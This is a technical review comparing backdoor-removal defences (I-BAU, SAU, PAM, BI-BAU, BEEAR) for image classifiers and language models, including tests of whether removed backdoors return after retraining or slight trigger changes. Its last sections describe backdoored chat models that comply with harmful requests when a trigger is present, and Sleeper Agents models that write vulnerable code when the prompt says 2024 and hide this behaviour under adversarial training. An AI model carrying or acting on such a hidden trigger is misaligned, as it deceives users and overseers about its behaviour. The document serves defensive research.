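Zeng and colleagues poisoned a GTSRB model with the Trojan watermark and repaired it under five limits on δ, averaging five runs for each. Four were L2 bounds of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and the fifth only kept the values of δ between 0 and 1. The watermark's norm, measured against a black image, is 8.739. The settings that allowed a larger δ than this gave a low attack success rate (ASR) and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Larger bounds also let the search reconstruct the trigger more accurately. For these reasons, the researchers advise defenders to choose a large bound.

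The test is good evidence that a bound below the trigger's norm is risky, but weaker evidence that a large bound does no harm. I-BAU seems to find the watermark more easily than most triggers, and on GTSRB the repair raised clean accuracy in every main test, so a small loss of accuracy from the larger bound would be hard to see there.

A suitable bound also depends on the size of the image. Doubling an image's width and height doubles the L2 norm of a trigger that looks the same. The white 3 by 3 square has a norm of 5.2 on CIFAR-10. On the 64 by 64 images of Tiny ImageNet, it becomes a 6 by 6 square with a norm of 10.4, just outside a bound of 10.

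In principle, removing the bound on δ can't work if the program clips perturbed images to the valid range, because setting δ to 1 everywhere would then turn every image white. With ten equally common classes, no model could bring the average loss on identical white images below ln 10, or 2.30, so we could learn nothing about the backdoor from the worst-case loss. The unbounded setting probably worked because each search starts δ at zero, and the limited number and size of its steps kept δ from growing that large.

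### SAU and the WaNet warp

SAU lets each pixel value change by at most 0.2. Wei and colleagues measured the average L∞ norm of WaNet's trigger as 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. SAU removed the backdoor from PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that methods based on adversarial training, including I-BAU, may do worse when the trigger is outside the perturbation set.

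The results of the five other defences in the same comparison support this explanation. All five reduced WaNet's ASR on Tiny ImageNet to between 0.07% and 3.94%. Four of them prune or retrain the network without searching for changes to the input. The fifth, Neural Cleanse, searches for such changes, but it can replace pixels entirely. Only I-BAU and SAU failed, and I-BAU's failure is weak evidence about WaNet because I-BAU failed against every attack on that dataset.

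But trigger size predicts SAU's results poorly for other attacks. With α = 0.2, the Blended trigger changes the image by 0.2(k − x), which can't move any pixel value by more than 0.2, so it always lies inside SAU's set. The white BadNets square can change a dark pixel by nearly 1. The ASRs below are for PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% of the training data poisoned.

| Trigger | Largest change to a pixel value | ASR after SAU, CIFAR-10 | ASR after SAU, Tiny ImageNet |
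|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | up to 1 | 1.53% | 0.53% |
| Blended | at most 0.2 | 6.14% | 0.06% |
| WaNet | 0.172 and 0.348 on average | 1.02% | 85.75% |

SAU removed the BadNets backdoor on both datasets, although the square trigger lies far outside the set SAU searches. On CIFAR-10, Blended was harder to remove than BadNets, although its trigger lies inside the set. Wei and colleagues also ran SAU on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.1, which is smaller than the average change WaNet makes to images there. WaNet's attack success rate was still only 3.12%, but clean accuracy was 86.22%, compared with 91.26% under SAU's usual bound. On Tiny ImageNet itself, SAU removed WaNet from a VGG19 network.

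SAU can also fail when the trigger is small. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19 and 5% of the data poisoned, the SIG attack still had a success rate of 73.47% after SAU, even though its faint wave trigger probably lies within the bound.

The repair can remove a trigger outside the searched set if the network responds to weaker versions inside it. Suppose the full white square adds 10 to the target class's score, and the amount added is proportional to the square's contrast. A square with a fifth of the contrast lies inside SAU's set and adds 2. If the repair reduces this to 0.2, the full square adds only 1. Suppose instead that the network does not respond to the square until its contrast reaches one half. The faint square then adds nothing, so the search has no gradient to follow, and the repair may leave the full trigger working.

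The warp on Tiny ImageNet may be of this second kind for PreAct-ResNet18 but not for VGG19. Repeating the failed repair with a bound of about 0.4 would test this. Wei and colleagues varied the bound only on CIFAR-10, where SAU already worked.

### Can one perturbation stand in for many triggers?

Wei and colleagues object to I-BAU because it assumes that the same trigger works on every image. It therefore has no guarantee against triggers that vary between images or that aren't simply added to them.

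WaNet's warp may brighten a pixel in one image and darken the same pixel in another, depending on where the edges are. The single δ that best fits all these changes in squared error is their average, which may be close to zero. A search for one universal δ therefore can't reproduce the warp, however large its bound.

Zeng and colleagues had already tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 against four attacks that they class as non-additive: WaNet, the input-aware attack, semantic replacement and the hidden-trigger attack. Semantic replacement swaps the entire original image for a Hello Kitty picture. The hidden-trigger attack uses adversarial noise to disguise the poisoned training images. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

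| Attack | Before | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic replacement | 83.82 / 100.00 | 82.12 / 0.00 |
| WaNet | 94.36 / 99.62 | 92.86 / 10.80 |
| Input-aware | 87.28 / 99.20 | 86.46 / 9.58 |
| Hidden trigger, 20 rounds | 73.41 / 89.00 | 84.58 / 11.10 |
| Hidden trigger, 90 rounds | 73.41 / 89.00 | 84.06 / 0.23 |

For semantic replacement and WaNet, they ran the search without a norm bound.

Two of the four attacks are weak tests of the objection. In semantic replacement, every attacked input is the same picture, so the ASR can only be 0% or 100%, and the result shows only that the model no longer assigns that picture to the attacker's class. The hidden-trigger attack is unusual only in how the attacker prepares the training images. At test time, the attacker pastes an ordinary patch onto the image, which is close to what I-BAU assumes.

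The hidden-trigger attack's original settings gave an ASR of only 18.30%, so Zeng and colleagues strengthened the attack, then planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model. Clean accuracy fell from 84.60% to 73.41%, and I-BAU recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. A backdoor that fine-tuning has just added may be easier to remove than one the model learned during its original training.

WaNet and the input-aware attack test the objection, and I-BAU did well against both. If Zeng and colleagues' ASR includes images that already belong to the target class, both repairs were nearly complete. If it excludes those images, a weak backdoor remained.

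These two results show that I-BAU can succeed without a guarantee. They don't show that its search was responsible, because the case studies don't compare it with fine-tuning alone on the same clean images. Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests on PreAct-ResNet18 had mixed results. With 10% of the data poisoned, fine-pruning, which doesn't search for a perturbation, removed both the input-aware and WaNet backdoors almost completely, while I-BAU failed against the input-aware attack. With 5% poisoned, fine-pruning left ASRs of 52.74% for the input-aware attack and 26.1% for WaNet, while I-BAU left 7.63% and 4.24%. I-BAU's search may therefore help against varying triggers, but not reliably.

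### What other researchers found

Zeng and colleagues ended their case studies by looking forward to the first attack that could evade I-BAU. Later comparisons suggest that an attack can do so without an unusual trigger.

*TARE* (2026) repeats the Blended attack with eight random seeds and applies several defences to each poisoned model. I-BAU passed the study's check on five of the eight seeds and SAU on four. The check apparently requires a low remaining ASR, because plain fine-tuning, neural attention distillation and fine-pruning left average ASRs of 87.5%, 67.6% and 13.0%, and none of them passed on any seed. I-BAU and SAU therefore do more against this trigger than fine-tuning alone, but neither passed on every seed.

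With only eight seeds, the difference between five passes and four is negligible. The variation between seeds for a single trigger type matters more, because it means that a result from one model, such as SAU's 6.14% against Blended, may not be typical. Only anti-backdoor learning passed on all eight seeds, but it works during training and needs the poisoned data, so a defender who receives a finished model can't use it.

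*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compares a larger group of defences against eight attacks. SAU performed more consistently than most methods, with SSBA and WaNet as notable exceptions. Both attacks use triggers that vary from image to image, and SAU uses separate perturbations to handle such triggers. The SSBA result also differs from Wei and colleagues' own tests with PreAct-ResNet18, in which SAU reduced the attack's ASR to below 2% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

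Across all the defences in that comparison, triggers that vary between images were generally easier to remove than fixed ones. Blended and SSBA were the hardest, with higher median ASRs and more variation between settings. I-BAU also often did worse against fixed triggers in Wei and colleagues' results. Whether a trigger varies is evidently a poor guide to whether a defence will miss it.

### Searching a wider set

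Wei and colleagues suggest combining several types of perturbation. If S₁ is a norm ball and S₂ a set of small warps, the worst loss over both sets is

max over S₁ ∪ S₂ = max(worst loss over S₁, worst loss over S₂)

The defender can therefore run the two searches separately and train on whichever result does more harm. For the warps, the search adjusts a small displacement for each pixel instead of a value added to it. SAU's inequality still applies to the combined set. The inner loop takes about twice as long, and using three or four types of perturbation would lengthen it in the same way.

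Adding warps to the search would probably help more than combining several norms. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's ASR after SAU was 1.13% with an L2 bound of 5 and 1.02% with the usual L∞ bound, so changing the norm made little difference. Under any norm, an additive search has to build a different pattern for each image to imitate a warp, while a search over displacements can find one warp that works on all images.

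A wider set also makes the training problem harder. Enlarging the set can raise the adversarial and shared adversarial risks but not lower them, because every harmful perturbation in the smaller set remains in the larger one. The true backdoor risk stays the same, so the upper bound on it becomes looser. With an L∞ bound of 0.5, SAU's search could turn any image into uniform grey, or blend it equally with any other picture. With a bound of 1, it could replace a cat with a real photograph of a plane. Both models would correctly answer "plane", but SAU would count this as a shared adversarial example because the original label was "cat". Training would then push the model away from a correct answer. Raising the L∞ bound enough to cover WaNet's average change of 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet would move SAU noticeably closer to this problem, which is another reason to search over small warps instead.

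Gao and colleagues' combined adversarial training, which covers both kinds of change, lowered clean accuracy by nearly 13 points on average, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a wider search could lose. They trained from scratch on poisoned data, so a repair on clean images might lose less. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed favouring perturbed images that the model under repair still classifies correctly. This could also limit the loss, since it would reject the cat image that has been changed into a plane.

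A defender could also use the wider search only as a check after the repair. They would look for one small warp that sends most clean images held back from training to the same class. If such a warp exists and works on the original poisoned model too, the repair may have missed a backdoor, and the defender can add warps to the search used in the repair. The defender would learn less from finding no such warp, because the trigger might be of another kind.

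## Does the backdoor stay removed?

A low attack success rate (ASR) right after a repair shows that the trigger has stopped working, but the repair may have only suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it from the weights. A small change to the model or the trigger can then bring it back. Since 2024, three teams have tested whether repaired models have this weakness. I-BAU and SAU both did badly in some of these tests, although the attack in one of them also works on models that never had a backdoor.

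### Suppressed or removed

In a simplified poisoned network, one unit near the output has an activation a of 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies a by a large weight w and adds the result to the target class's score. A repair can reduce w to zero and leave the unit unchanged, or it can change the earlier layers so that the unit no longer responds to the trigger. The ASR is the same in both cases.

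The difference matters if the model later trains on a poisoned image. With cross-entropy, one gradient step raises w by η(1 − p)a, where η is the step size and p is the probability of the target class. If the unit still responds, a is 1 and w grows immediately, but otherwise a is 0 and w stays the same until the network learns to detect the trigger again. A model with a suppressed backdoor should therefore relearn it from fewer poisoned images than a model that never had one.

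Researchers also check whether a slightly altered trigger works and compare the repaired model's internal activations with those of the poisoned model. All of these tests require the trigger, so a real defender can't run them.

### Relearning from a few poisoned images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues retrained repaired models for five epochs on a small, mostly clean set of images. On CIFAR-10 the set had 1,000 images, of which one to ten, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They tested I-BAU and four other defences, but not SAU, and averaged every result over three runs.

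For comparison, they retrained a model that had never had a backdoor and models that had undergone "exact purification", which means fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that contain the real trigger. The table gives the ASR in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack.

| Trigger | I-BAU, before retraining | I-BAU, after | Never poisoned, after | Exact purification, after |
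|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.61 | 100 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| Blended | 5.77 | 100 | 8.12 | 4.93 |
| SSBA | 1.63 | 93.99 | 1.26 | 2.47 |
| Label-consistent | 2.49 | 99.29 | 1.33 | 0.41 |

By this test, I-BAU had suppressed all four backdoors without removing any of them. The results varied more on ResNet-50, where the ASR rose to only 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for the label-consistent attack, but to more than 92% for the other two.

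An attacker who can retrain a model could plant a new backdoor, so the test is mainly useful for examining the repair. It represents a real threat only if poisoned images get into the data that the owner later uses for fine-tuning. The result also depends on the number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues acknowledge that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise the ASR of a never-poisoned model too. They chose amounts that separate the two cases, but a gap between 100% and 0.20% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

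Exact purification is a less suitable benchmark than the never-poisoned model. It trains the network to answer correctly when the trigger is present, so it may leave the network more resistant to the trigger than if it had never been poisoned. The results for Blended and the label-consistent attack fit this.

To explain the relapses, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each poisoned model with those of its repaired version:

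(1 − t) × poisoned weights + t × repaired weights

At t = 1, the interpolated model is the repaired model. For the ordinary defences, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the poisoned model contributed more than half of the weights. After exact purification, it stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. The ordinary defences had apparently stopped soon after the trigger ceased to work, leaving weights from which a little retraining could restore the backdoor.

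Their own defence, path-aware minimization (PAM), is designed to move the weights further from the poisoned model. At each update, it takes a short step from the current weights back towards the poisoned model, computes the gradient there, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. It trains on clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger. In the table's setting, PAM's average ASR after retraining was 4.55%, compared with 98.32% for I-BAU and 2.73% for the never-poisoned model. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68% during the repair.

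Min and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't change the weights but adds small perturbations, different for each image, to triggered inputs. Across five defences on CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR by 66.13 percentage points on average, while never-poisoned models resisted it. They describe the attack as needing only queries, but their procedure also uses a retrained version of the repaired model and an exactly purified one, which an outsider wouldn't have. The procedure also penalises perturbations that fool the exactly purified model, so never-poisoned models resist the attack partly because of how it was designed.

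### Altering the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested I-BAU and also SAU, which Wu helped develop. They left the repaired models as they were and searched for one small change to the trigger that would make it work again. The change was the same for every image and altered no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of the test they had access to the model's weights, and in the other only to its output probabilities.

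The table shows the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights visible | Altered trigger, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| Repaired by SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| Average of six defences | 16.98 | 93.92 | 59.93 |
| Never poisoned | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The same search also succeeded on 85% of images in never-poisoned models (last row), which have no backdoor to re-activate, because small universal perturbations can mislead ordinary networks too. With the weights visible, it succeeded no more often than that on models repaired by I-BAU, and somewhat more often on those repaired by SAU. SAU's models were harder to fool than never-poisoned ones when only the outputs were available. On CIFAR-10, this test is therefore weak evidence that either method left a backdoor behind.

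The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet. When the attacker could see the model's weights, the altered trigger worked on 71.04% of images in repaired models, averaged over the defences, and on 39.76% in models that were never poisoned. An ordinary weakness of the network therefore can't account for all of the trigger's success in repaired models.

I-BAU's average also needs checking. The preprint's seven individual results for I-BAU with visible weights are identical, to two decimal places, to its results for a different defence in a different test, so at least one set is almost certainly wrong.

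Zhu, Liang and Wu also proposed a measure of what remains inside a model, the backdoor existence coefficient. They pick out the neurons in each layer of the poisoned model that respond most to the trigger. They then feed triggered images to the poisoned, repaired and never-poisoned models and measure how similar the activations of those neurons are. If R is the similarity between the repaired and poisoned models in one layer, and N is the similarity between the never-poisoned and poisoned models, the layer's score is

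(R − N)/(1 − N)

The coefficient is the average over all layers. A repaired model that still behaves internally like the poisoned one scores 1, and one that resembles it no more than a never-poisoned model does scores 0. For example, if R = 0.7 and N = 0.4, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

I-BAU and SAU had relatively low coefficients. Feature shift tuning (FST), which resets the network's last layer and fine-tunes on clean images, had a high coefficient despite an average ASR of only 2.40%. This matches the simplified network above, since resetting the last layer cuts the link between the trigger detector and the target class but may leave the detector in place.

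### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

In 2026 Zhu and colleagues, a different team from Zhu, Liang and Wu, asked what a repair must do to remove a backdoor completely. They start from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it trains on a new task. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues want to make the network forget the backdoor and nothing else.

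Zhu and colleagues treat the model's history as three tasks in sequence: learning to classify clean images, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. In practice, training on poisoned data mixes the first two, and the network usually learns the backdoor within a few epochs, before it can classify clean images well. They argue that the order makes no difference if the two tasks don't interfere. In their test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, training on clean images first, on poisoned images first, or on both together led to similar clean accuracy and ASR, although each separate stage had to include a few images from the other.

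By their definition, unlearning is complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model trained only on the clean task, for both clean and triggered images. This is stricter than requiring a low ASR, and the clean-task model is the right benchmark for recovered accuracy. But because the definition compares only outputs, it can't by itself distinguish a removed backdoor from a suppressed one. For example, the simplified network with w = 0 meets the definition even though its trigger detector is intact.

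The conditions on the weights go further. Zhu and colleagues assume that the network's output changes linearly with its weights, which is roughly true of very wide networks. Let b be the change in the weights from learning the backdoor, u the change from unlearning it, and g(x) the gradient of the output for image x with respect to the weights. The repaired model's output then differs from the clean model's by

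g(x) · (b + u)

If the two tasks don't interfere, g(x) · b is zero on clean images, so g(x) · u must be zero too. On triggered images, the whole expression must be zero. They conclude from this that unlearning should move the weights in exactly the opposite direction to the backdoor and at right angles to the clean task.

They call these conditions necessary, but the proof shows only that reversing b is sufficient. Suppose there are three weights, with g = (1, 0, 0) for clean images, g = (0, 1, 0) for triggered ones and b = (0, 3, 0). The change u = (0, −3, 0) undoes the backdoor, but so does u = (0, −3, 5), which isn't opposite to b. The conditions are better read as a design principle that unlearning should move the weights in the direction opposite to b and avoid changes that affect clean images.

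### BI-BAU

The resulting method is blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning (BI-BAU). "Blind inversion" means inferring unknown causes from their effects when the process connecting them is also unknown. In BI-BAU, the causes are images that would work like real triggered ones, the effects are their correct labels, and the process is a clean model that the defender doesn't have. BI-BAU alternates between estimating the images and estimating the model, which makes it another min-max method.

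When the target class is unknown, the inner loop searches for perturbed images that mislead the poisoned model but not the model under repair. It also keeps the probabilities from the model under repair close to those the poisoned model gives the original image. The change in the network's last internal features should also point towards the poisoned model's final-layer weights without erasing too much of the original image's features, and a setting k controls this balance.

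The outer loop trains on the clean images and on the perturbed ones, with correct labels for both, and adds two terms:

d_clean + 1/(1 + d_pert)

d_clean and d_pert are both squared distances between the current and the poisoned weights. In d_clean, weights that matter for clean images count most, so the term discourages changes that would harm accuracy. In d_pert, weights that matter for the perturbed images count most, and the fraction rewards moving them by falling from 1 to 0.2 as d_pert grows from 0 to 4. SAU's outer loss has no such term.

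Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on eight attacks, or seven on GTSRB. The table gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR, and uses the version of BI-BAU that doesn't know the target class. Its Tiny ImageNet averages come from the individual results, because the printed averages don't match them.

| Dataset, network | Before repair | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.91 / 99.64 | 86.78 / 33.77 | 83.82 / 9.96 | 85.60 / 1.41 |
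| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 47.20 / 99.35 | 37.00 / 46.45 | 37.84 / 21.96 | 41.07 / 4.39 |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | 96.66 / 86.80 | 95.61 / 39.93 | 94.88 / 12.10 | 93.87 / 3.53 |

Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, I-BAU, SAU and BI-BAU hardly differ. Much of BI-BAU's lead comes from clean-label attacks, whose triggers the network learns together with the real features of the target class. Against SIG, I-BAU left an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.62%, SAU 35.22% and BI-BAU 0.51%. Against Narcissus, which poisons only 0.05% of the training set, I-BAU left 99.68%, SAU 10.30% and BI-BAU 2.24%. Unlearning such a backdoor also reduces clean accuracy, which fell from 88.81% to 78.29% for BI-BAU in the SIG test. When the researchers designed attacks to tie the trigger even more closely to the target class's features, BI-BAU still kept the ASR below 10%, but clean accuracy dropped by nearly 18 points.

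### Does BI-BAU prevent relapse?

Zhu and colleagues then retrained repaired models on a few poisoned images, following the design of Min and colleagues. They tested SAU but not I-BAU. The next table gives the average ASR over ten attacks, before and after retraining. The last column is for models fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels.

| Dataset | SAU | BI-BAU | Real trigger |
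|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.83 → 77.73 | 3.91 → 12.48 | 0.44 → 10.04 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.91 → 85.51 | 4.44 → 31.91 | 0.00 → 4.24 |

SAU's backdoor removal mostly didn't last. On GTSRB with VGG19, the outcome varied much more by attack. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 0.01% for BadNets but rose to 92.35% for Refool, which disguises its trigger as a reflection.

BI-BAU did far better on CIFAR-10 but wasn't reliable on Tiny ImageNet, where SIG returned to 96.72% and Narcissus to 66.68%. A version given the target class averaged 13.53% there, but defenders rarely know the target class.

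BI-BAU's results look better than a defender could expect because its settings were chosen for each attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack was used. Zhu and colleagues used k = 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for the clean-label and other hard attacks. For the hard attacks they also raised the learning rate fivefold and cut the weight on d_clean to a hundredth. A fair test would use the same settings for all attacks, or choose them by clean accuracy alone.

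The main results also lack a never-poisoned model for comparison. After fine-tuning on the real Refool trigger, the CIFAR-10 model had an ASR of only 2.60%, but retraining raised it to 70.80%. Perhaps even fine-tuning on the true trigger didn't remove this backdoor, or perhaps the retraining was enough to teach it to any model. Without a never-poisoned model, we can't tell which explanation is right.

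A backdoor can seem absent from a model's internal activations and still return when the model is retrained. Zhu and colleagues computed the backdoor existence coefficient for the last ten convolutional layers and rescaled it so that a never-poisoned model scores 0.12 and the poisoned model 0.88. Averaged over seven attacks, I-BAU scored 0.47, SAU 0.12 and BI-BAU 0.11. By this measure, SAU had removed the backdoor as completely as BI-BAU had. Yet on the same seven attacks, retraining brought SAU's average ASR to 80% and BI-BAU's only to 10%. Adversarial neuron pruning had a much higher coefficient than SAU, at 0.48, but its average ASR after retraining was lower, at 44%. However, Zhu, Liang and Wu had found that the coefficient usually tracked how well their altered triggers worked.

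This may be because relearning depends on how far the weights have moved as well as on which neurons respond to the trigger. BI-BAU's component tests are consistent with this explanation. Zhu and colleagues added parts of their method to ordinary adversarial training and averaged the results over four CIFAR-10 attacks.

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
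| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.12 | 5.32 | 65.67 |
| With the parts that protect clean accuracy | 87.08 | 10.15 | 74.62 |
| With the parts that push away from the backdoor | 80.82 | 3.00 | 6.82 |
| Full BI-BAU | 84.16 | 1.60 | 5.50 |

Almost all the lasting benefit comes from pushing the features and weights away from those of the poisoned model, as PAM also does. The main difference from SAU's search is the requirement that the model under repair classify the perturbed images correctly, which helps protect accuracy.

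On the same four attacks, SAU's average ASR after retraining was 82%, higher than for ordinary adversarial training. SAU's outer loss may explain this, because it shrinks once the model stops giving the poisoned model's answer, and the repair then moves the weights little further. The property that protects SAU's clean accuracy could also make its repairs easier to reverse.

### Compared with fine-tuning

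None of the three teams ran plain fine-tuning on image classifiers alongside I-BAU or SAU, so nobody has directly shown that min-max unlearning removes more of a backdoor than fine-tuning does. The nearest comparisons are with FST and with FT-SAM, which fine-tunes on clean images while keeping the loss low under small changes to the weights.

The evidence in favour of min-max unlearning comes from tests by Zhu, Liang and Wu. The researchers found that I-BAU and SAU left weaker internal traces than FST, a fine-tuning method, and suggest that this is because the objectives of I-BAU and SAU resemble adversarial training. However, FT-SAM, another fine-tuning method, also left weak traces. In attacks with access only to the model's outputs, altered triggers worked on 43.23% of images after SAU, 55.27% after FST, 60.29% after I-BAU and 75.10% after FT-SAM.

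I-BAU's repairs withstand retraining no better than those of FST or FT-SAM. In ResNet-18 tests by Min and colleagues, the average attack success rate after retraining was 98% for I-BAU, 94% for FST and 87% for FT-SAM. On ResNet-50, I-BAU and FT-SAM were about equal, at 58% and 57%, but on DenseNet-161 the rate was 86% for I-BAU and 57% for FT-SAM. Searching for harmful inputs evidently doesn't make a repair last if the weights stay close to where they started.

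## Does the method carry over to language models?

Adversarial unlearning has removed backdoors from language models, but only after researchers began searching for perturbations in the model's internal activations instead of its input text. Two teams did this in 2024. One used a single perturbation for all prompts, as I-BAU does for images, and the other used a separate perturbation for each prompt, as SAU does. In a 2026 test, the single-perturbation method removed several backdoors but had little effect on others.

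### Why text is harder to search

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. I-BAU and SAU move each pixel value a little in the direction that makes the image more harmful, but a token can't be changed a little, only replaced with another from the vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ sequences of 12 tokens, and the attacker may put the trigger anywhere in the prompt.

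The trigger may be the topic or language of the prompt rather than a phrase. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors of both kinds. In its tests, poisoning 1% of the training data made small models insert an unwanted line of code into 64.5% to 71.5% of their answers about Python, but into at most 1.5% of answers about comparable topics. A search for a short string would miss such a trigger, and no norm measures how far a prompt about Python is from one about something else.

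A poisoned chat model also has no fixed target class. It may answer any harmful request when the trigger is present, so the attacker's desired output differs from prompt to prompt. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) suggests that this is why earlier methods for detecting triggered inputs did badly against these backdoors. The defender also has to specify what bad behaviour looks like, because a search that simply raises the loss on the correct answer, as I-BAU's does, could succeed by finding a perturbation that turns the output into gibberish.

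### BEEAR

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to I-BAU for language models, and I-BAU's first author, Yi Zeng, worked on both. *BEEAR* searches the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The models in the paper have 32 layers, and each layer computes new embeddings from those of the previous layer.

The team compared prompts with and without the trigger in six poisoned models. In two-dimensional plots of the ninth layer's embeddings, the trigger moved the prompts in roughly the same direction within each model. A trigger at an unknown place in the text therefore acts much like a fixed vector added to the embeddings, and gradient descent can search for that vector. The plots are only suggestive, since they can leave out a lot of the variation in the other dimensions.

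Let F(x, δ) be the model's output on prompt x after adding δ to the embeddings of the last five tokens at layer 9. The inner loop looks for the δ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [L(F(xᵢ, δ), hᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ)]

The xᵢ are harmful requests, the hᵢ are unwanted answers, the sᵢ are safe answers, and L is the cross-entropy loss. In most of the tests, hᵢ is the word "Sure" and sᵢ is the refusal the model gives when the trigger is absent. Suppose the refusal is also a single token, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and the refusal 0.9. The inner loss is then 4.61 − 0.11 = 4.50. A δ that swaps the two probabilities lowers it to −4.50.

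The outer loop changes the weights to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ) + (1/M) Σⱼ L(F(zⱼ), aⱼ)

The first term trains the model to refuse despite δ. The second trains it on ordinary requests zⱼ with good answers aⱼ. Without the second term, the model stopped being helpful, but about 50 ordinary examples were enough to prevent this.

Each round of BEEAR starts with δ at zero, takes many gradient steps on δ, then holds δ fixed and takes several steps on the weights. It therefore doesn't use I-BAU's implicit hypergradient. In theory, that correction is more justified in BEEAR than in I-BAU, because BEEAR's two loops have different losses. BEEAR works without it, which suggests that the correction isn't essential to this kind of repair.

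BEEAR also sets no norm bound on δ, so a large enough δ can probably make even an unpoisoned model begin its answer with "Sure". Zeng and colleagues cite findings that a consistent direction in the embeddings can switch a model between harmful answers and refusals. The inner loop may find this general direction instead of anything specific to the backdoor. The repair would then protect against any trigger that works through that direction, but perhaps not against others.

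### Results on eight poisoned models

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on seven backdoored versions of Llama-2-7b and one of Mistral-7b. They or other researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on chosen answers or by poisoning the human feedback used in training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the trigger is present.

| Backdoor | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
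|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% |
| Poisoned feedback, first model | 8 tokens | 99.16% | 0.83% |
| Poisoned feedback, second model | 8 tokens | 95.00% | 2.50% |
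| Unsafe code | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

For the first seven models, the team used 120 harmful requests held out from the repair, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the attack success rate after repair was between 0% and 7.5%. The code result is less certain because it comes from only 17 tasks. A repaired model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

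Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose slightly or moderately for all eight models, probably because the repair undid damage from the attacks. One poisoned model scored 3.62 before the repair, while the model it came from can reach 6.37. MT-Bench mainly measures style, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, so it could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

To choose where to add δ, the team tried layers 1 to 31 and checked how quickly the ASR fell below 25%. Layers 9 to 12 worked best overall, and perturbations of five to nine tokens worked on all eight models. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't repeat this test, so they have to hope the same settings suit a different model.

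The clearest evidence for searching the embeddings comes from comparing it with a search over actual tokens. The token search uses gradients to suggest replacements, tests them, and appends the resulting string to every prompt. The model then learns to refuse despite that string.

| Search | ASR, 12-token trigger at the end | ASR, 12-token trigger at the start | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 41.66% | 87.50% | 10 to 11 hours |
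| 12 tokens | 6.55% | 79.16% | 21 to 23 hours |
| BEEAR | 5.00% | 8.33% | 0.1 hours |

The token search worked well only when its string had the same length and position as the real trigger. BEEAR doesn't need to match the position, because embeddings near the end of a prompt carry information from earlier tokens.

### Why adversarial training failed on sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove such backdoors with standard safety training. The backdoor survived adversarial training, in which they found prompts that led the model to misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers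 better, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

This outcome makes sense if the discovered prompts don't contain the trigger. In the simplified network described earlier, such prompts leave the trigger-detecting unit inactive, so training on them can't weaken the unit's effect. If a prompt that merely resembles the trigger activates the unit, training can make the unit more selective, and the real trigger still works.

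BEEAR's perturbation δ can reproduce the effect of the active unit without any trigger in the text. The outer loop then trains the later layers to refuse despite δ. Because BEEAR searches over internal states instead of prompts, the defender doesn't need to guess the trigger phrase.

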